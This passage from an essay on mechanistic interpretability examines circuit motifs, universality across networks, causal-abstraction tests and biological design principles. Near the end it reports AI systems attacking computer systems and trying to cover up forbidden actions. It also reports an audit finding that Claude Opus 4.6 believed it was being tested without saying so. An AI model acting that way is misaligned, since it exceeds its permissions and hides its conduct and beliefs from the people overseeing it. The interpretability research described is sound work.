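Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore suggest that universality may mean learning either a common shape or a linear projection of it. This definition is too broad, because keeping only the first two coordinates is also a linear projection, but it discards the second number, and no network could add with what remains. The specific finding about the disc is stronger evidence than the general definition.

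Despite the similarity in the first layer, the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remain. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had checked that the layer of neurons doubled the angle but had not explained how. The disagreement is also partly about the word "algorithm", which McCracken and colleagues use for the strategy of the whole network and earlier researchers used for the circuit belonging to one circle.

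### Testing an abstract description

If a motif is defined structurally, as a particular subgraph, then multiplying through attention is a different motif from averaging two points and taking absolute values. A search for either subgraph would miss what the networks have in common. Both can fit a computational definition, such as combining positions on a circle to find a remainder. That definition captures a real regularity, but a researcher can also make it so loose that it fits networks that don't perform this computation.

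The main check on a claimed algorithm is an intervention test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the principle that a network and the algorithm it implements must respond alike to counterfactual changes. Suppose a network adds hours on a 12-hour clock and represents them as points on one circle. A researcher runs it on 1 + 7 and on 2 + 8, then copies the combined point from the second run into the first. The answer should change from 8 to 10 if the network uses the clock algorithm, but stay the same if it uses the pizza algorithm, because that algorithm puts the combined point at the circle's centre in both runs.

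Before making the swap, the researcher has to decide which part of the network's activity corresponds to the combined point. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) stresses that a network implements an algorithm only relative to such a mapping. If a computer may search for mappings of any complexity, the test becomes worthless. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping will match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed every intervention test for a task they could not perform, choosing between two names.

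Simple mappings are safer but can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions, one that varies with a property of the input and another that changes the output. For example, a language model may have one direction that varies with whether the subject is "man" or "woman", and another that switches the verb from "is" to "are". A mapping that links the two would make the subject's gender appear to determine the verb. They found false features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

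A convincing test therefore needs controls as well as a successful swap. The researcher should limit the form of the mapping before the search, then fit the mapping on some inputs and test it on others. The same search should fail on an untrained network, and also for an algorithm that the trained network is known not to use, such as choosing a verb by gender. For modular addition, the description should also predict errors that rival descriptions do not, as the pizza formula did when Zhong and colleagues left a network with a single circle.

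## Whether motifs are a middle level between case studies and laws

A successful activation swap shows that an abstract description fits the network tested, but not that it will fit others. Researchers hope that motifs will carry over from one network to another, even if no motif occurs in all of them.

### From one circuit to every network

A case study can be very detailed. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", which changed the likely ending of the second line. The same edit had no effect at other positions. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their method missed the features.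 The case study shows that planning happens, but not under what conditions.

A law would cover every trained network, or at least every network of a broad class. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error L falls smoothly as its number of parameters N grows, provided that it has enough data and training:

L(N) = (N₀/N)^α

Here N₀ is a constant, and they estimated α at about 0.076. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore reduces the error by about 16 percent, because 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84. The formula holds over a huge range of sizes, but nobody could work out from it that a model plans its rhymes. Mathematical theories of learning tend not to predict specific mechanisms either. For example, Gerken and Kessel's theorem about ensembles doesn't predict that networks will contain curve detectors.

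A motif would support statements of an intermediate form: in networks that meet condition C, pattern S has effect F, except in cases E. For unioning over cases, C might be that later layers need one response to things that earlier layers represent separately. S is a set of separate detectors with positive weights to a common one, and F is that removing one pathway makes the common detector miss only the cases that pathway handled. E would include circuits where more direct routes carry the same evidence. Any of these four parts could be wrong, so the statement is worth testing.

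Some definitions blur this intermediate level. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes a motif as a circuit pattern shared across models. That definition excludes a pattern that occurs fifty times in InceptionV1 and nowhere else, but includes a car detector that forms once in each of two models. Repetition within a network and repetition across networks are separate findings.

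### Universality with and without shared features

The universality hypothesis is that the same features and connections recur across networks. According to Olah and colleagues, establishing it would require researchers to characterize several features, show that the same features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity would not be enough to show that two features are the same, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to many of the same photographs. By 2020 they had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four vision models. A few simple features also formed in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

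Olah and colleagues described three possibilities. If universality is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it for every model. If it is partly true, only some lessons would transfer between models. If it is mostly false, researchers would have to study a few models that matter to society and start again when those models change. Olah and colleagues compared this last case to a world where every species has cells with completely different organelles and proteins, and where biologists might give up on studying cells in general.

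They might still find motifs, though. Conant and Wagner found that most feedforward loops in yeast have the same wiring but are made of unrelated genes. Similarly, the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on rearrangements of five objects learned different sets of matrices but, according to their paper, combined them in the same way. The "in between" possibility therefore has at least two versions.

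| What recurs across networks | What a researcher can take to a new network |
|---|---|
| Features and the circuits that connect them | A catalogue of what to look for and where |
| Some features, such as edges and curves | A catalogue for the early layers only |
| Motifs, but few particular features | Expectations about how the new features connect |
| Neither | Methods of investigation |

In the third case, a researcher would still have to identify the features of each new network before recognizing a motif. For example, they would have to know that a circuit's detectors respond to left-facing and right-facing views before calling it a union of those views. Recognizing the motif would save work afterwards, because the researcher would already have a good guess about the weights.

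### Design principles in biology

Philosophers of biology have debated a similar middle level for longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Systems and Synthetic Biology*, systems biologists often stress the limits of studying molecules and pathways in isolation. They look instead for "design principles", such as the rule that negative autoregulation speeds up a response. Many philosophers doubt that biology has laws or general principles, because living things vary widely and depend heavily on historical accident.

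Green (2015), in *Revisiting Generality in Biology*, argues that the two sides have different kinds of generality in mind. A design principle is a general dependency between structure and function under formally defined constraints. Green calls this "constraint-based generality", and it doesn't require a pattern to be common. For example, Ma and colleagues found that, within the constraints of their model, a three-enzyme network that adapts robustly must contain one of two core designs. This would be true even if only one species used either design. A Z-score measures a different kind of generality, because it depends on how often a pattern occurs in real networks.

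Constraint-based generality suits motifs in trained networks because it requires a general claim to state the conditions under which it holds. It also relates specific models to general types, so a biologist can treat the galactose system as an incoherent feedforward loop and ask how much it differs from the general type. Green argues that constraint-based principles can unify parts of biology without reducing biology to a more basic science.

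Mechanistic explanations usually describe a system's parts and what each part does. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Levy and Bechtel argue that when a behaviour depends mainly on how the parts are connected, an explanation can be better for omitting what the parts are made of. Alon's network motifs are among their examples. In *Design sans adaptation* (2015), Green, Levy and Bechtel add that biologists can ask which design suits a task without assuming that natural selection produced it for that task. Researchers can therefore use a motif to explain what a circuit does even if its origin is disputed.

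Philosophers disagree about whether a design principle explains a mechanism or does something else. *Design Principles as Minimal Models* classifies its main example, integral feedback (a rule that pushes a quantity back to a fixed target), as a minimal model. A minimal model leaves out almost everything about the real systems and explains why very different ones behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter. The disagreement has practical relevance for neural networks. The mechanistic explanation of the dog-head circuit identifies a right-facing detector, which an experimenter can remove. A design explanation would show why a network needs two pathways to recognize dogs in either pose and reject a jumble of dog parts. Researchers have part of the mechanistic explanation, but nobody has proved the design explanation.

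Braganza and Beck (2018), in *The Circuit Motif as a Conceptual Tool for Multilevel Neuroscience*, propose circuit motifs as a source of hypotheses with testable consequences at several levels, from cells to behaviour. Neuroscientists can now switch particular cells on and off while an animal behaves, and with so many possible manipulations and measurements, experiments without clear hypotheses will produce spurious results. The problem is worse in an artificial neural network, where an experimenter can edit any of billions of weights.

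### A motif withdrawn

The history of superposition shows how a motif can be little more than a label. Olah and colleagues listed superposition among patterns they saw "over and over". Cammarata, who brought the idea of motifs from systems biology to interpretability, now rejects the example that introduced superposition in 2020, a circuit that seemed to spread a car feature over dog neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he writes that this was the only such circuit the team showed and the only one he ever saw, and that no later neuron reads the car back out of that combination. He knows of no second published circuit with the right shape.

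Cammarata now also contends that the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape found in both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article. In 2020 the team explicitly denied that the neuron was detecting something the two have in common.

Cammarata proposes a motif called recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. In this motif, a developing neuron comes to detect new cases related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The final mixture looks arbitrary to someone who hasn't seen the earlier steps.

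His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata added ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and in larger versions that neuron split into several for specific cars. The smallest versions did not have the most mixtures of unrelated things, as they should have if networks mix them when they run out of neurons.

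This experiment could have contradicted him, so it is stronger evidence than another reinterpretation of an old neuron. Recursive generalization is harder to test, because almost any two things are related in some way and an investigator can usually find a link afterwards. A stricter test would be to take a neuron partway through training, predict which cases it will add next, and check the prediction against the finished network.

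Cammarata extends the argument to language models. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he found that about 90 percent of neurons had one main job when he counted positive and negative activity separately. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. He cautions that these figures depend on how much weak activity an auditor includes and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how top models work. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, because knowing what most neurons respond to doesn't explain how they produce an answer together.

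### Patterns that depend on the graph

A motif may also reflect how an investigator draws the graph. Learned features largely replaced neurons as nodes after 2020, but some researchers are now returning to neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model raises the probability of "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A researcher who looked only at its inputs would conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated subjects, but one who looked at its output would see something like a union over cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

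Arithmetic is another example. In the limitations section of *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), a joint review by researchers at five organizations, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that transformers place numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task instead contain "lookup table features", each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs. The substitute networks behind these graphs are trained to preserve information but not geometry, so they can break one smooth curve into many separate features. Depending on the method, a researcher studying addition would therefore describe either a rotation or a large union.

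Changing the method altered the circuit for another numerical task too. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* examines how GPT-2 judges which number is greater, and describes "intriguing differences" from the circuit that earlier researchers had found with other tools. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies with neurons as nodes and reports analogous results. Researchers can be more confident in a pattern that persists when the nodes change, and they can check this without training a new model.

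### Patterns that depend on their surroundings

According to *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology*, one reason to look for motifs is that they can help identify modules, which simplify the analysis of the rest of the network. This works only if a module behaves much the same way when connected to something else.

A small example shows how new behaviour can come from combining simple parts. Suppose a circuit can be in state 1, 2 or 3, and it receives three kinds of input:

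- Input a moves the circuit from state 1 to state 3.
- Input b moves it from state 2 to state 1.
- Input c moves it from state 3 to state 2.

Each input leaves the other states unchanged, so repeating an input has no further effect. But the sequence a, b, c takes state 1 to state 2 and state 2 to state 1. A circuit that keeps receiving this sequence will alternate between the two states, although no single input can make it cycle.

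Dehghani (2026), in *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits*, applied this kind of analysis to two standard motifs from neuroscience. In winner-take-all competition, the most active group of neurons silences the others through shared inhibition. In divisive normalization, a pooled signal scales down the activity of a whole population. Connecting the first circuit to the second produced a cycle in which the states of both changed together, which did not occur when they were unconnected. A search through every possible interface in the model showed that the cycle did not depend on one special choice of connection.

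A researcher who knew only what each motif does alone would not expect the joint cycle, but Dehghani could calculate it from the rules of the parts and how they connect. The result therefore counts against treating motifs as interchangeable building blocks, though it doesn't rule out explaining a larger circuit by its motifs.

The larger structures that contain the feedforward loop also differ between networks. *Topological Generalizations of network motifs* describes how the loop can grow by duplicating one of its nodes, X, Y or Z, along with that node's connections. The gene networks of bacteria and yeast extend it only by duplicating Z, so that one pair of regulators controls many targets, as GLN3 and DAL80 do in yeast. The worm's neurons extend it differently. A gene network and a nervous system can therefore share the loop as a motif but use it in larger structures that process information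 in different ways.

### Four tests for a motif

These objections suggest four requirements that a pattern should meet before researchers treat it as more than a useful name.

Someone who has never seen the original examples of a motif should be able to apply its definition. Milo and colleagues' network motifs pass this test because a computer can search for them. Circuit motifs often don't, partly because the word "circuit" is itself hard to define. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) examines the idea that circuits compete for survival during training and finds that the idea's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit. A workable definition of unioning over cases might require that two features are seldom active together, that both have positive weights to a third feature, and that the third still responds to either one when the other is gone.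 Two researchers could then label the same set of circuits separately and measure how often they agree.

The pattern should also recur more often than the architecture forces it to. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made this point about neurons that connect to their neighbours, and Zambra and colleagues found the same leading patterns in classifiers before and after training. Cammarata's experiment is another reason to vary the architecture. The unreadable mixtures in InceptionV1's last layer disappeared when he improved the design, although they had looked like a general property of neural networks.

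A third requirement is that circuits with the pattern should also have the function. Green's account describes this dependency between structure and function, and Ingram and colleagues denied that it holds for the bi-fan. Merullo and colleagues' repair of the colour task is a good example of how to test for it, because they used a mechanism from another task to make the repair.

A few successes are not enough. Suppose a pattern has the expected function in all of n instances chosen at random. At 95 percent confidence, the share of exceptions among all instances could still be as high as

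1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a claim about a motif holds in all three instances studied, it could still fail in up to 63 percent of all instances, at 95 percent confidence. With thirty instances, that limit falls to about 10 percent. These figures assume that the instances were chosen at random. Published circuits are usually the ones that researchers managed to understand, so the real uncertainty is larger.

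Finally, the motif should lead to a successful prediction in a network that was not used to define it. Predicting the effect of editing a circuit's weights, as Olah and colleagues planned to do for the dog-head circuit, is too easy a test for a motif. Anyone with the weights of a small circuit can calculate the effect of an edit without knowing that the circuit is an instance of a motif, and Olah and colleagues noted that statements about small enough circuits become questions of mathematics.

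A motif is useful when researchers can use it to predict weights or behaviour that nobody has measured yet. For example, a researcher might find mirrored detectors and a merged detector in an unfamiliar vision model and, before looking at the weights between the two pathways, predict that they inhibit each other. The prediction should be more accurate than a guess based on how often any two features in those layers inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues considered a harder test, in which researchers find a feature in an artificial network and biologists then discover it in animals. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

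### Where researchers now put their effort

The 2025 review encouraged researchers to move from single prompts to broader descriptions. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare interpretability with biology, where molecular biology, systems biology and ecology describe life at different levels for different purposes. They expect interpretability to need a similar patchwork of models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen call attribution graphs "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. Researchers have often found the general method by studying many related prompts together, and the review suggests automating this by merging the prompts' graphs.

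Merging graphs would also help the study of motifs, because an edge that appears in hundreds of graphs is closer to a standing connection, like those in a gene network, than an edge that appears once. By August 2025, Neuronpedia users had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, though they chose the prompts for their own purposes and not as a representative sample.

Since then, two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now favours work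 likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey gives practical reasons. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less. Complete accounts of a model's mechanisms have been hard to obtain, while translating its internal activity into text has been easier.

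*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. An auditor can use such a description without knowing which features produced the belief or how they connect. The description also gives no direct evidence of whether the features form a loop, a union or anything else, so progress with this method will not settle questions about motifs.

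Lindsey's team is also studying how models think at "different levels of abstraction", which allows for a middle level, though it need not consist of wiring patterns. At Goodfire, Cammarata wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly, with AI agents running the experiments on a large scale. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use agents to describe neurons and then test how well the descriptions predict when those neurons activate.

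If this approach works, it will weaken one of the original arguments for motifs, because agents that can study every neuron need a shortcut less than a small team working largely by hand. People would still need some way to summarize millions of descriptions. Agents could also test motifs on a scale that was impractical in 2020. For example, they could look for left-facing and right-facing pathways in Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 at every size, and check whether the pathways still inhibit each other when the network has many more neurons than it needs.
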